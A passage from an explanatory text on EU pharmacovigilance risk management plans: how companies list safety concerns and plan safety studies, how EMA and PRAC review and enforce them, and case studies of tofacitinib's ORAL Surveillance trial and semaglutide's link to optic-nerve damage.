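| The harm is well known and needs no further study, and doctors follow the advice on managing it | Severe allergic reactions, where doctors already take precautions |
| The harm is known and does not affect the balance of benefit and risk | A mild headache that soon passes |
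| Other reasons | Permanent loss of fertility, when nearly all the patients are over 60 |

Most of these judgements depend on the disease. Reversible hair loss hardly matters to someone with a life-threatening cancer, so a company could leave it off the list for a cancer drug, but it could not use that reason for an acne tablet. The judgements can also change over time. Routine monitoring may be enough for Stevens-Johnson syndrome at first, but if reports from ordinary use raise a signal, the company should treat it as an important identified risk and consider studying how often it occurs.

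A risk can also belong on the list even when doctors have good advice on managing it. In one of EMA's examples, patients in trials of a new kind of oral medicine died of infections, and the product information recommends regular blood counts. Serious infections still belong on the list because people will take the medicine at home and nobody knows whether the blood counts will protect them.

The third reason in the table is the most disputed. BfArM objected to the idea that a harm stops being important once doctors manage it well, because practice differs so much between countries. It also feared that risk measures might become less effective after the harm was removed from the list. In the final template, EMA asks companies to support this reason with evidence of standard practice in each member state where the medicine is already authorised. This is a safeguard for older medicines, but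 a new medicine may not yet be authorised in any member state. The company then has to argue from how doctors handle the same harm with other medicines.

In responses that EMA published, Boehringer, Gilead, Regeneron and several other organisations asked it to drop the requirement to explain omissions. They feared that companies would have to write a justification for every side effect in the product information, repeating material from their periodic safety reports. NDA Group called the value of the section for these explanations "extremely dubious" and warned that it could become the longest in the plan.

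EMA kept the duty, but the final template lets companies group their omissions under the headings in the table, so they can give one reason for leaving out a dozen minor side effects. This resolves most of the complaint about length. The complaint about repetition is weaker for a new medicine, which often has no periodic reports yet, although Regeneron also noted that the application contains a summary of clinical safety.

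The company writes this section only for its first application, and the text is locked once the authorities approve the plan. If a dismissed harm later proves serious, anyone with access to the plan can look up why the company dismissed it.

Section SVII.1.1 covers only risks. Reasons for leaving a knowledge gap off the list go on the exclusion forms in module SIV, but that module's table of groups with few trial participants has no space for a reason. A company that excluded nobody with heart disease but enrolled only 12 such patients enters "12" and is not asked to explain why that is enough. EMA does expect a general discussion in SIV of what the gaps mean for later users. Its checklist for writers and assessors also includes a question about whether unstudied parts of the target population have led to suitable entries on the list.

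### Should a lack of data count by itself?

Since Revision 2, gaps where the company has no data and no reason to suspect a risk have normally stayed off the list. EMA writes in the template that "the absence of data itself does not automatically constitute a safety concern".

This sentence closely matches one that BfArM proposed in 2016. BfArM complained that companies often copied the groups excluded from their trials into missing information. It suggested saying that the absence of data "does not constitute a risk" and requiring evidence of a potentially different safety profile. EMA's version is slightly softer because it includes the word "automatically" and sets a looser ground for listing a gap.

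The argument for the rule is that important entries are hard to spot in a long list. When the draft came out, *Pharmaceutical Technology* (2016) quoted EMA as wanting to direct resources to where the need for more information and risk minimisation was greatest. Most trial programmes leave out much the same groups of patients. If every group went on the list, the lists for most medicines would look alike, and a doctor would learn little about any particular medicine. The company would also have to say how it would monitor each entry, so it would either start studies that were unlikely to find anything or write "routine monitoring" next to many entries. BPI, a German industry association, noted that unnecessary studies also burden the people who take part in them.

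EMA asked in the consultation whether to give priority to a focused list or to matching the plan to the periodic safety reports. The drug companies Gilead, Otsuka, Regeneron and UCB preferred the focused list, as did the Guild of Healthcare Pharmacists, which had no studies to pay for. BfArM and the companies Baxter and CSL Behring wanted the documents to match, partly because they thought two meanings of "important risk" would confuse people.

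The main argument against the rule is that a company can only give a reason to expect a different safety profile if it already knows something about the medicine or the patients. For example, doctors had prescribed carbamazepine for decades before researchers linked its severe skin reactions to the HLA-B\*1502 gene variant. Before then, a company that had run its trials only in Europe would have had no particular reason to expect a different risk in Asian patients, and under the present rule it could have left those patients off the list. The rule is weakest for new kinds of medicine, because everyone knows less about them and it is harder to give a reason for any particular gap.

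A supporter of the rule could reply that listing Asian patients might not have helped much, because the entry would have named no specific harm and the company might have just waited for reports. That is a fair objection to listing every untested group. It is weaker where a study would be cheap or many people will soon use the medicine, and the looser ground would let companies and assessors list those cases.

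BfArM wanted companies to give reasons for listing gaps, but it opposed a provision in EMA's draft that would let a company remove a potential risk or an item of missing information if no feasible work was likely to reveal more about it. BfArM replied that a harm may be real and relevant even if nobody can study it, and gave birth defects as an example. By its estimate, the risk of birth defects is impossible to follow up adequately for more than 90% of old drugs, yet patients would obviously want to know that the question was open. EMA kept the provision in the final version.

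This dispute is about the purpose of the list. An entry that nobody can act on is useless in a work plan, but removing it misleads people if the list is also a public statement of what nobody knows. The plan's public summary repeats the list, and BfArM warned that lay readers would take "important risk" to mean a risk that matters to patients. A patient who finds no mention of heart disease in the summary cannot tell whether the company studied people with heart disease or had no reason to worry about them. The full plan gives the numbers in module SIV, but few patients will read it.

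CSL Behring proposed a way to serve both purposes. The company would list all the important risks, mark each one "yes" or "no" according to whether it needed extra work, plan work only for those marked "yes", and explain each "no". The proposal dealt with risks, but it would also work for gaps. The list would be longer, but readers could see the open questions, the plan, and which questions the company was not studying. BfArM suggested keeping the old meaning of "important risk" and giving the shorter list another name, such as "risks to be followed up". EMA adopted neither idea. EMA (2024) plans to issue a revised template alongside the third revision of Module V, which would give it a chance to reconsider them.

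Another objection is that the company makes the first judgement. It knows the medicine best, since it ran the trials and measured how the body handles the substance. But it also pays for the studies that entries may lead to, and an entry could put doctors off prescribing the medicine. A company that wants a short list can find the reasons for expecting a difference unconvincing, without hiding anything.

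PRAC's assessors can disagree and ask for an entry, and they can see much of what the company left off in the forms in SIV and SVII.1.1. They are well placed to challenge a bad reason for leaving something off, but because they work mostly from the company's own file, it is harder for them to notice a reason for listing it that nobody has thought of. Under Revision 2, the assessors have to supply a reason to list a gap if the company sees none, whereas if every gap were listed by default, the company would have to argue for removing it.

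## Attaching a study or a monitoring duty to each entry

Once the company has listed its safety concerns, it has to say in Part III, the pharmacovigilance plan, how it will learn more about each one. For an important potential risk, it looks for evidence that would confirm or refute the suspicion. For an important identified risk, it tries to find out how often the harm occurs, how severe it is and which patients are most likely to suffer it. For missing information, it has to collect the data that the trials did not provide.

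EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module V* (2017) separates routine activities, which the law requires for every medicine, from additional ones such as registries, cohort studies, trials and laboratory work. Not every entry needs its own study, because EMA accepts that routine monitoring may be enough for a well-characterised concern, and one study can cover several entries. But assessors have to check that Part III of the plan covers every entry, and that routine monitoring is adequate wherever the company proposes nothing more.

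### What routine monitoring can settle

Routine monitoring starts when a doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a medicine has caused harm reports it to the company or a national authority. The report goes into EudraVigilance, EMA's database. The company and the authorities then search the reports for signals, partly by checking whether a harm is reported more often with one medicine than with others.

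A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Let *a* be the number of reports on the medicine that mention the harm and *b* the number that do not. Let *c* and *d* be the same two counts for all other medicines. Then:

ratio = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Suppose the database holds 500 reports on the new painkiller, and 10 of them (2%) mention severe liver injury. Among a million reports on other medicines, 5,000 (0.5%) mention it. The ratio of the two percentages is 4, which is a good reason to look closer, but it does not mean the painkiller makes liver injury four times as likely. The reports contain no count of the people who took the painkiller without harm, doctors leave many reactions unreported, and a newspaper story about the painkiller can prompt them to report cases they would not otherwise have reported.

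The company can learn more from the reports by using a targeted questionnaire. When a doctor reports a liver injury, for example, the company sends a standard set of questions about the patient's alcohol use, hepatitis infections, other medicines and earlier blood tests. EMA strongly encourages companies to share their questions with other companies that ask for them, to make the answers useful for analysis and reduce doctors' paperwork.

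The company can also compare the reported cases with the number to expect without the medicine. If patients have taken the painkiller for 200,000 person-years, and severe liver injury affects one person in 100,000 each year without it, the company should expect two cases. Nine reports would be alarming, since chance alone would produce nine or more cases only about once in 4,200 times. Two reports would be only weak evidence that the painkiller doesn't cause liver injury, because doctors may have seen other cases and not reported them.

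Routine monitoring works best for harms that are rare, distinctive and quick to appear, such as a severe allergic reaction. It works badly for heart attacks in elderly patients, because heart attacks are common in that group anyway. EMA's guidance on safety studies, *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VIII* (2017), notes that cancers and birth defects are also difficult to detect this way because they appear so long after treatment.

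Monitoring through side-effect reports is weakest for missing information. If a painkiller's entry is "use in patients with severe renal impairment", few such patients will take the drug, and their doctors may blame any decline on the kidney disease. An absence of reports could mean that the painkiller is safe for these patients or that hardly any of them have taken it.

Readers of Part III can't easily see how many entries depend on ordinary reporting, because EMA tells companies to describe there only routine work beyond reporting and signal detection. Whether work counts as routine or additional depends on normal medical practice. If PRAC asks for the results of a blood test that doctors would do anyway, the work is routine, but if it asks doctors to send blood to a particular laboratory for antibody testing, which they would not normally do, the work is additional.

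### The three categories of required study

A study belongs in Part III only if EMA or a national authority in the EU has required it. If only the FDA wants a study, the company leaves it out, so the plan is not a full record of the research on a medicine. The studies fall into three categories, according to the legal force of the requirement:

| Category | What the study is | Legal basis | Status |
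|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A condition of the authorisation, because the answer is key to the balance of benefit and risk | Articles 9(4)(cb) and 10a(1)(a) of Regulation 726/2004; Articles 21a(b) and 22a(1)(a) of Directive 2001/83/EC | Mandatory, with penalties |
| 2 | A specific obligation under a conditional authorisation or one granted in exceptional circumstances | Articles 14-a (14(7) until 2019) and 14(8) of the Regulation; Article 22 of the Directive | Mandatory, with penalties |
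| 3 | A study that the authorities require in the plan but do not make a condition | No article of its own; the general duty to operate a risk management system, in Article 104(3) of the Directive | Legally enforceable |

The Regulation applies to medicines that the Commission authorises for the whole EU, and the Directive to those that national authorities approve. For category 1, the first article in each pair lets the authorities impose a study at approval, and the second lets them impose one afterwards.

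The authorities may impose a category 1 study when they have concerns about a medicine's risks and the results would significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. By definition, every important potential risk would affect that balance if confirmed, so the authorities could justify imposing a study for many of the entries on a typical list. They have to judge which results matter enough to make the authorisation depend on them, so a study of the same design could be in category 1 for one medicine and category 3 for another.

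When the authorities impose a study on a medicine already on sale, the company has 30 days from notification to ask for a chance to respond in writing. The Commission or the national authority then withdraws or confirms the obligation. If confirmed, it becomes a condition of the authorisation. If several medicines share a safety concern, the authorities must encourage the companies to run one joint study, but they cannot force them to cooperate.

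#### Conditional authorisations and exceptional circumstances

Category 2 exists because the EU sometimes approves a medicine on less evidence than usual. The Commission can grant a conditional authorisation when a medicine for a life-threatening or seriously debilitating disease addresses an unmet need, patients would lose more by waiting for full data than they risk by starting early, and the company is likely to produce the rest of the data later. The studies that will provide those data are the company's specific obligations, and they often examine how well the medicine works as well as its safety. When the company has met all its obligations, it can get an ordinary authorisation.

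The EU can authorise a medicine in exceptional circumstances if its maker shows that it will not be able to provide comprehensive data, for example because the disease is too rare to recruit enough patients or because collecting the evidence would be unethical. The company must still meet specific obligations, such as following every treated patient in a registry, but the authorities do not expect these to bring the evidence up to the usual standard.

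### Choosing a design

The company first chooses whether to observe ordinary treatment or intervene in it. Under EMA's rules, a study counts as non-interventional (observational) only if doctors prescribe the medicine in the usual way, the protocol does not decide which patient gets which treatment, and patients undergo no extra tests. The company can use existing records, interviews and blood samples from normal care.

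Because of the ban on extra tests, a study becomes a clinical trial and falls under stricter rules if the company has to test patients' hearing and their doctors would not normally do that. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation has replaced the law that Module VIII cites on this point. In *GVP Module VIII*, Jonker (2023) told drug companies that EMA would have to revise the module's definitions.

A cohort study is often the natural choice for investigating a suspected harm. The company follows people who take the medicine and calculates how often the harm occurs. The comparison group is usually patients who take another medicine for the same illness.

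The two groups may differ in ways unrelated to the medicines. Suppose doctors prefer the new painkiller for patients who have already had a stomach bleed, so these patients make up 30% of the people on the new tablet but only 10% of those on an older one. Each year, 5% of patients with a previous bleed have another, and 1% of the other patients have a first, whichever tablet they take. The rate on the new tablet is then 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1% = 2.2%, and on the older one it is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4%. The new tablet appears to raise the risk of bleeding by more than half, even though the choice of tablet makes no difference.

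If the records show earlier bleeds, the company can correct for the difference by comparing patients with similar bleeding histories. Otherwise the most reliable remedy is to assign patients to the two tablets at random. A large simple trial, which enrols many patients and collects only essential information on each, keeps this fairly cheap. Regulators sometimes need a randomised trial even after approval, as they did for the arthritis drug tofacitinib.

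Other designs suit particular problems:

- In a case-control study, researchers start with people who have suffered the harm and check whether they were more likely to have taken the medicine than similar people who have not. This works well for a very rare harm such as liver failure, because a cohort would need a huge number of patients to produce a few cases.
- In a self-controlled study, researchers compare periods when a patient was taking the medicine with periods when the same patient was not. Fixed differences between patients drop out. It suits a tablet that people take now and then and a harm that appears quickly, but not a medicine that people take every day for years.
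- In a registry, doctors collect the same information on everyone with a particular disease or treatment. Registries are particularly useful for rare diseases and for groups such as pregnant women.

A registry still needs a comparison group to show whether the medicine causes harm. Suppose the migraine tablet's maker registers 300 pregnancies and finds nine babies with major birth defects. About 3% of all babies have one, so the company should expect roughly nine even without the tablet. To detect a modest increase, it would have to register many more pregnancies and compare them with those of women with migraine who took something else.

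### Deciding whether the study can be done

Assessors check whether each proposed study is necessary, feasible, non-promotional and able to provide the missing knowledge, and whether its timetable is realistic. EMA does not set a minimum study size, so feasibility depends mostly on how many suitable patients the company can find and how large an effect it needs to detect.

Take severe renal impairment and the painkiller. Suppose 2% of these patients have a serious bleed each year on an older painkiller, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 4% at the usual level of significance. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

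*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *n* is about 1,140. If 200,000 people start the painkiller each year and one in 200 has severe renal impairment, the whole EU has 1,000 suitable patients a year. If the company can use health records covering a tenth of them, it gets 100 patients a year and needs more than 11 years to reach *n*.

The company could add records from other countries, which may be expensive or incompatible. It could also settle for detecting a tripling, which takes about 375 patients in each group, or just under four years of recruitment. But even with 400 patients in each group, the study would have only about a 38% chance of detecting a doubling, so a clean result would not mean that the painkiller was as safe for these patients as the older one. PRAC has to decide whether to accept weaker evidence in a few years or insist on stronger evidence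 that the company may never obtain.

The company should check these numbers before it promises anything. EMA recommends a drug utilisation study, which describes who takes a medicine and how, as a first step towards designing a safety study. Companies may also run simple database counts while they write the protocol, and doing so does not mark the start of data collection.

The records themselves may be unsuitable. Databases built for insurance payments can cover millions of people, but they often lack laboratory results and long-term follow-up of patients. For this entry the company needs measurements of kidney function, because a code for "kidney disease" does not show how severe the disease is. The company may have to check a sample of diagnoses against the patients' medical notes.

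In the meantime, the company could run a small trial, giving the painkiller to perhaps eight people with severe renal impairment and eight with healthy kidneys and measuring how much builds up in their blood. The trial would take months, and doctors could use the result to choose a dose. It could not show how often patients bleed, so the company would still need the cohort study unless the drug hardly built up at all.

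### One row of the summary table

All of this ends up in a table at the end of Part III, with one row per study, grouped by category. If PRAC accepts the cohort study as category 3 and the painkiller goes on sale at the start of 2027, its row might look like this:

| Study and status | Summary of objectives | Safety concern addressed | Milestones | Due dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REN-01, cohort study in severe renal impairment. Planned | To compare, over one year, the rate of serious bleeding in adults with severe renal impairment who start the painkiller and in similar adults who start an older one | Use in patients with severe renal impairment | Protocol submission | 31/03/2027 |
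| | | | Final report | 31/12/2032 |

Patients enter the study from 2027 to 2030, the last patients finish their year of follow-up at the end of 2031, and the company then has a year to write the report. So the entry could stay open for six years after launch, during which about 6,000 people with severe renal impairment would start the tablet.

EMA requires a date for the final report of every study, but expects interim milestones only if the authorities ask for them. For a study this long, PRAC would be wise to ask for at least a report on recruitment. If the company had found only 40 patients by the end of 2028, PRAC would know four years before the deadline that the study was recruiting too few patients.

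Some of the sample rows in the template are not good models. In one, the final report is due a month before the protocol. In another, from category 2, a single long-term study covers pregnancy, breastfeeding, old age, children under 14, and liver and kidney impairment, and its only milestone is an annual report. One study seems unlikely to find enough patients in all these groups, and the row sets no deadline for reporting whether it did.

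A third sample row, closer to the painkiller's entry, links "safety in renal impaired patients" to a study of whether doctors reduce the dose as the product information recommends. Such a study could not show whether patients on the reduced dose come to harm.

### PRAC's review of protocols

Before a company starts an observational study in category 1 or 2, it must send the protocol to PRAC. If a single member state requests the study and it takes place only there, the national authority reviews it instead, according to EMA's *Post-authorisation safety studies (PASS)*. The company can ask for a meeting beforehand to clarify what the study must show.

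One member of PRAC, the rapporteur, drafts an assessment, and the committee has 60 days from submission to reply. It can endorse the protocol, object to it, or tell the company that the study is a clinical trial and needs approval under the trial rules. It can object only if the design does not meet the study's objectives or the study would promote the medicine.

A company could promote a new medicine by paying thousands of doctors to enrol patients in a "safety study", which would get the doctors used to prescribing it. EU law bans studies that promote a medicine and limits payments to doctors to compensation for their time and expenses.

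If PRAC objects, the company revises and resubmits the protocol, which can add months before any patient enters the study. The study cannot start without PRAC's written endorsement. Once it is running, the company also needs endorsement for any substantial change, such as a smaller sample or a different outcome, so it cannot quietly replace a difficult question with an easier one.

Category 3 studies have weaker checks. PRAC reviews the protocol only if it has asked for it, although the company can also volunteer it for scientific advice. If PRAC had not asked for the REN-01 protocol, the company could have designed the study to detect a tripling of the risk without discussing the sample size with anyone. Many entries for missing information could depend on such studies, so it seems a mistake to leave the review to PRAC's discretion.

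### When a company does not deliver

The company must submit the final report of an imposed observational study within 12 months of the end of data collection. If it needs longer, it should ask PRAC for a waiver at least three months before the report is due. The 12 months start only when the complete dataset is available, so a study that recruits too slowly can run for years without breaking this rule. For such a study, the fixed dates in the plan and the authorisation matter more.

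When the results arrive, the company has to consider whether the authorisation needs changing and, if so, apply for the change. PRAC can recommend varying, suspending or revoking the authorisation. If EMA's medicines committee disagrees, it has to give its scientific reasons.

If a study is late or never happens, the consequences depend on the category. A conditional authorisation lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it at least six months before it expires. At each renewal, EMA reviews the company's progress on its specific obligations and can recommend changing them or letting the authorisation lapse. An authorisation in exceptional circumstances does not expire annually, but the authorities reassess it every year and can end it if the company has not met its obligations.

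The annual renewal puts more pressure on a company than any other rule here, because the company has to act to keep the medicine on the market. Decisions can still be slow. Translarna (ataluren), a medicine for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received a conditional authorisation in 2014. EMA's committee first recommended against renewing it in 2023, after further studies had failed to confirm that it worked, but the Commission did not end the authorisation until March 2025. That case was about benefit, and the company had run the studies. When a study is unfinished, regulators have even less evidence for taking a medicine away from patients who believe it helps them.

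A company with an ordinary authorisation does not have to prove its progress every year. Under Article 116 of the Directive, the authorities may vary, suspend or revoke an authorisation if the company has not fulfilled its conditions, which include category 1 studies. Suspending a useful medicine because a report is late would punish patients for the company's failure, so the threat is not very credible unless the unanswered question is serious. Varying the authorisation is more practical. For example, the authorities could advise against using the painkiller in severe renal impairment until the company produces its data.

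Article 116 does not mention studies that appear only in the plan, so it is much less clear what would happen if the company abandoned REN-01. The authorities could write to the company, set a new date, or make the study a condition, which would move it to category 1. The last option is probably the strongest, but the authorities would have to show that the results would significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk.

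Fines leave a medicine available to patients. For centrally authorised medicines, Commission Regulation (EC) No 658/2007 allows the Commission to fine a company up to 5% of its annual EU turnover, and to add daily payments of up to 2.5% of its average daily turnover until it complies. EMA investigates before the Commission decides. Member states set their own penalties for nationally authorised medicines.

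The Commission does not appear ever to have fined a company for failing to deliver a safety study, although a fine of 5% of a large company's EU turnover would far exceed the cost of most such studies. The best-known investigation, which EMA opened in 2012 at the Commission's request, was about Roche's handling of tens of thousands of side-effect reports, and it appears to have closed without a fine. Companies still have other reasons to deliver studies, including their reputation with the regulators who will assess their next medicine. Smaller fines that the Commission was willing to impose would probably do more to get late studies delivered than huge ones it does not use.

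## Two medicines whose plans can be compared with what happened later

Tofacitinib, sold as Xeljanz, is a pill for rheumatoid arthritis and some other immune diseases. Before it reached the EU market, its maker, Pfizer, listed cancer and heart disease as suspected harms, and a large trial tested for both. The trial also revealed a risk of blood clots in the lungs, which Pfizer had not listed. Semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells for diabetes and obesity, had been on the EU market for seven years when regulators concluded that it can damage the optic nerve.

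### What Pfizer listed for tofacitinib

Tofacitinib blocks Janus kinases (JAKs), enzymes that pass on signals involved in inflammation. Pfizer applied to sell it in the EU in October 2011, and EMA's medicines committee recommended refusal in April 2013 and again, after a re-examination, in July. The reasons in EMA's *Assessment report* (2013) include infections, cancers, holes in the gut, liver injury and raised blood lipids. The committee had so many open questions that it could not agree on a risk management plan.

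The evidence on heart disease was mixed. Patients' LDL cholesterol rose on tofacitinib, and rose more at the higher dose, which was a reason to expect heart attacks. But in the main trials, 12 patients on tofacitinib had a cardiovascular event in 2,098 person-years, a rate of 0.57 per 100. On adalimumab, an established arthritis drug, 3 patients had one in 179 person-years, a rate of 1.68 per 100. Pfizer argued that tofacitinib did not appear to raise the risk. The rate on adalimumab was about three times as high, but one event more or fewer would have changed it by a third.

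The committee noted that the cancer rate had risen between the second and third years of treatment and that nobody had found a mechanism. Pfizer offered to run a large randomised trial against adalimumab after approval.

TGA's *AusPAR Xeljanz Tofacitinib citrate* (2015), a report by Australia's medicines regulator, reproduces the list from the plan that Pfizer filed there in June 2013:

| Category | Entries |
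|---|---|
| Important identified risks | Serious infections; low neutrophils; low lymphocytes; anaemia; raised blood lipids |
| Important potential risks | Cancer, including lymphoma; cardiovascular risk; holes in the gut; raised liver enzymes and possible liver injury |
| Missing information | Pregnancy; breastfeeding; vaccination; children; combination with other arthritis drugs; severe liver impairment; mild or moderate liver impairment; severe kidney impairment; moderate kidney impairment; hepatitis B or C; raised liver enzymes before treatment |

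Six of the eleven gaps concern the liver or kidneys, and none concerns old age, which later became a main reason for restricting the drug. The Australian assessors asked Pfizer to add reduced kidney function and a longer QT interval as potential risks. Neither Pfizer's list nor these additions included blood clots.

The European Commission approved tofacitinib for rheumatoid arthritis in March 2017. Pfizer's EU plan may have differed from the Australian one in some entries, but it covered the same two main suspected risks. *XELJANZ 5 mg, comprimé pelliculé* (2017), by France's health technology assessment body, HAS, describes the studies in the EU plan. The main one was A3921133, a safety trial to investigate cancer and cardiovascular risk, with results due in 2020. Pfizer also had to monitor infections and lymphocyte counts in patients who stayed on tofacitinib after the main trials, and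 to use European and American patient registries.

HAS acted on the open questions straight away, citing worries about long-term safety and advising French doctors to keep tofacitinib mainly for patients in whom an injected biological drug had already failed. French patients therefore got some protection from the two suspected harms about three and a half years before Pfizer told doctors the trial's results.

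### The ORAL Surveillance trial

Trial A3921133, better known as ORAL Surveillance, ran from March 2014 to July 2020, according to *Risk of extended major adverse cardiovascular event endpoints with tofacitinib*, a later analysis of its data. It had therefore been running for three years when the Commission approved tofacitinib. The researchers enrolled 4,362 people aged 50 or older with active rheumatoid arthritis and at least one additional cardiovascular risk factor, such as smoking or high blood pressure. They chose these patients because cardiovascular events are more common among them, so a difference between drugs would show sooner.

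The researchers randomly assigned 1,455 patients to 5 mg of tofacitinib twice a day, 1,456 to 10 mg twice a day, and 1,451 to a TNF inhibitor, an injected drug that blocks an inflammatory protein. Patients in the TNF inhibitor group received adalimumab in North America and etanercept elsewhere. Patients and doctors knew which treatment each patient was receiving.

The trial had two main outcomes. One was a major cardiovascular event, meaning a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular disease. The other was any cancer except non-melanoma skin cancer. Ytterberg and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in January 2022, and *Efficacy and Safety of Filgotinib in Rheumatoid Arthritis Patients*, a study of a related drug, gives the main figures for the two tofacitinib doses combined:

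| Outcome | Tofacitinib | TNF inhibitor | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major cardiovascular event | 98 patients (3.4%) | 37 patients (2.5%) | 1.33 (0.91 to 1.94) |
| Cancer | 122 patients (4.2%) | 42 patients (2.9%) | 1.48 (1.04 to 2.09) |

A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, so 1.33 means that the rate of cardiovascular events was about a third higher on tofacitinib. The confidence interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

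ORAL Surveillance was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that one drug is not worse than another by more than an agreed margin. *JAK inhibitors and adverse cardiovascular events*, a 2026 review, explains that Pfizer and the regulators had set the margin at 1.8. Tofacitinib would pass if the upper end of its confidence interval was below that. It failed on cardiovascular events, where the upper end was 1.94, and also on cancer.

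A drug can fail the test without causing harm. The cancer interval lies entirely above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the extra cancers. The cardiovascular interval runs from a rate 9% lower than on a TNF inhibitor to one 94% higher. After about four years of follow-up in more than 4,000 high-risk patients, the researchers still could not rule out that tofacitinib was at least as safe for the heart as a TNF inhibitor.

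Regulators restricted the drug for both reasons. Pfizer warned doctors of the results in March 2021, according to its second letter to them, *Xeljanz DHPC* (2021), sent that July. In June, PRAC recommended that four groups take tofacitinib only if they had no suitable alternative: people over 65, current and past smokers, people with other cardiovascular risk factors, and people with other risk factors for cancer. Pfizer announced the recommendation in *XELJANZ® Safety Review Recommendation Issued in the European Union* (2021).

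PRAC could justify this without proof of cardiovascular harm because most of these patients could take a TNF inhibitor instead. A possible extra risk is a good reason to prefer an equally effective drug, even if it would be a poor reason to deny treatment to someone with no other option. The size of the risk also mattered. *Janus Kinase Inhibitors in Rheumatoid Arthritis* reports the trial researchers' estimate of one extra cancer for every 55 such patients who took tofacitinib instead of a TNF inhibitor for five years, and one extra cardiovascular event for every 113.

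In January 2023 PRAC adopted EMA's *Assessment report* (2023) on five JAK inhibitors. ORAL Surveillance had tested only one of them, so the makers of the other four faced questions raised by a competitor's trial. According to *Long-Term Cardiovascular, Thromboembolic, and Malignancy Safety of Janus Kinase (JAK) Inhibitors*, a 2026 review, the main uncertainty left by the trial is how far its results apply to other JAK inhibitors or to patients at lower risk.

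### The clots that were not on the list

The independent board that monitored safety in ORAL Surveillance noticed something else before the trial ended. More patients on the 10 mg dose were having a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, and more were dying. Pfizer told EMA on 12 February 2019, and EMA's *Assessment report* (2019) gives the counts up to that month:

| | Tofacitinib 5 mg | Tofacitinib 10 mg | TNF inhibitor |
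|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a lung clot | 9 | 17 | 3 |
| Lung clots per 1,000 person-years | 2.7 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Hazard ratio for lung clots, against TNF inhibitor | 2.99 (0.81 to 11.06) | 5.96 (1.75 to 20.33) | |
| Deaths | 19 | 28 | 9 |
| Hazard ratio for death, against TNF inhibitor | 2.11 (0.96 to 4.67) | 3.28 (1.55 to 6.95) | |

Lung clots explained few of the deaths, since the trial's reviewers attributed only two to them. Infections, cardiovascular disease and cancer killed more patients.

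By 2 March 2017, a few weeks before the EU approval, Pfizer had seen lung clots in 28 of the 7,061 arthritis patients who took tofacitinib in its earlier trials, a rate of 1.2 per 1,000 person-years. Clots are more common in people with rheumatoid arthritis anyway, so this rate was hard to interpret without a comparison group, and the comparison groups were tiny. In the randomised parts of those trials, patients on methotrexate or adalimumab had no lung clots in a combined 498 person-years. At the rate later seen on TNF inhibitors in ORAL Surveillance, Pfizer could expect about 0.45 cases in that group, with a 64% chance of seeing none. Patients on placebo had one lung clot in 243 person-years, so tofacitinib looked, if anything, safer than placebo. Even with hindsight, EMA found no clear signal of clots in these trials.

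Animal studies had given no clear warning either, though EMA noted that researchers had measured clotting too rarely to catch a brief change. Pfizer would therefore have had some difficulty justifying an entry for clots on its own data in 2017. By 2019, EMA could also cite clots in patients on other JAK inhibitors, and such evidence from related medicines can support an entry for a potential risk.

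The problem showed up at the 10 mg dose. If the researchers had tested only 5 mg, the EU dose for arthritis, they would have had nine cases against three, and an interval that included no increase. The higher dose mattered in practice because the Commission had approved it in July 2018 for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, as a starting treatment and for some patients' continuing treatment.

Regulators acted quickly once they knew about the risk. Doctors received a warning letter in March 2019. In May, while PRAC reviewed the evidence, EMA temporarily banned the 10 mg dose for patients at high risk of lung clots. These included women on combined hormonal contraceptives and anyone with a previous clot, cancer or heart failure, according to *Tofacitinib (Xeljanz)*, a notice in the MHRA's Drug Safety Update. In October PRAC replaced the ban with lasting warnings, after outside experts advised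 that such patients could still take tofacitinib with precautions. It told doctors to avoid long-term use of 10 mg in colitis patients at risk of clots, and to give the drug to people over 65 only if they had no suitable alternative. The review ended with the Commission's decision on 31 January 2020, according to EMA's timetable.

At PRAC's request, Pfizer also added clots in the veins and lungs to the list as an important identified risk, without ever having listed them as a potential one. It added death from any cause as an important potential risk, because the earlier trials had not shown the increase seen in ORAL Surveillance.

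The new entries changed what Pfizer had to study. The company added a laboratory study to find out why the clots occurred and which patients were most at risk. PRAC told it to add clots and deaths to the objectives of its ongoing and planned studies, and to analyse the 10 mg dose separately. Pfizer also had to find out whether doctors were following the new advice. The European arthritis registries were already recording clots and deaths, but without an entry in the plan, no study had clots as its main question.

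Pfizer was still revising the plan years later. The EMA's *Tofacitinib Risk Management Plan* (2023), version 31.2, lists the milestones for a French study of how doctors use the drug as "TBD" because regulators were still assessing them.

### Semaglutide and the optic nerve

NAION (non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy) is damage to the front of the optic nerve from a loss of blood flow. It usually causes sudden loss of vision in one eye, which is often permanent.

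The EU first approved semaglutide in February 2018, as Ozempic, for type 2 diabetes. Danish authorities received the first reports of NAION in patients on the drug in the summer of 2024. After two studies based on Danish health registers, the Danish Medicines Agency urged PRAC to open a separate review, according to the agency's *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect* (2025). By the end of May 2025, the agency had received 28 reports of NAION, 15 from users of Wegovy, the obesity version, and 13 from users of Ozempic.

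The question could not be settled from the reports, because diabetes also raises the risk of NAION. PRAC also looked at laboratory studies, clinical trials and the published literature (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Eye disorder is a ‘very rare’ side effect of weight-loss drugs*, 2025). In June 2025 it concluded that NAION is a very rare side effect, which may affect up to one user in 10,000. EMA was the first regulator to reach that conclusion, according to pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk obesity drug linked to rare cause of sight loss*.

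The company's own trials were too small to have much chance of answering this. Suppose one untreated person in 10,000 develops NAION each year and semaglutide doubles the rate. By the formula for study size, researchers would need to follow about 235,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of showing the increase. Only national registers and large health databases come close to those numbers, and only after many people have taken the drug.

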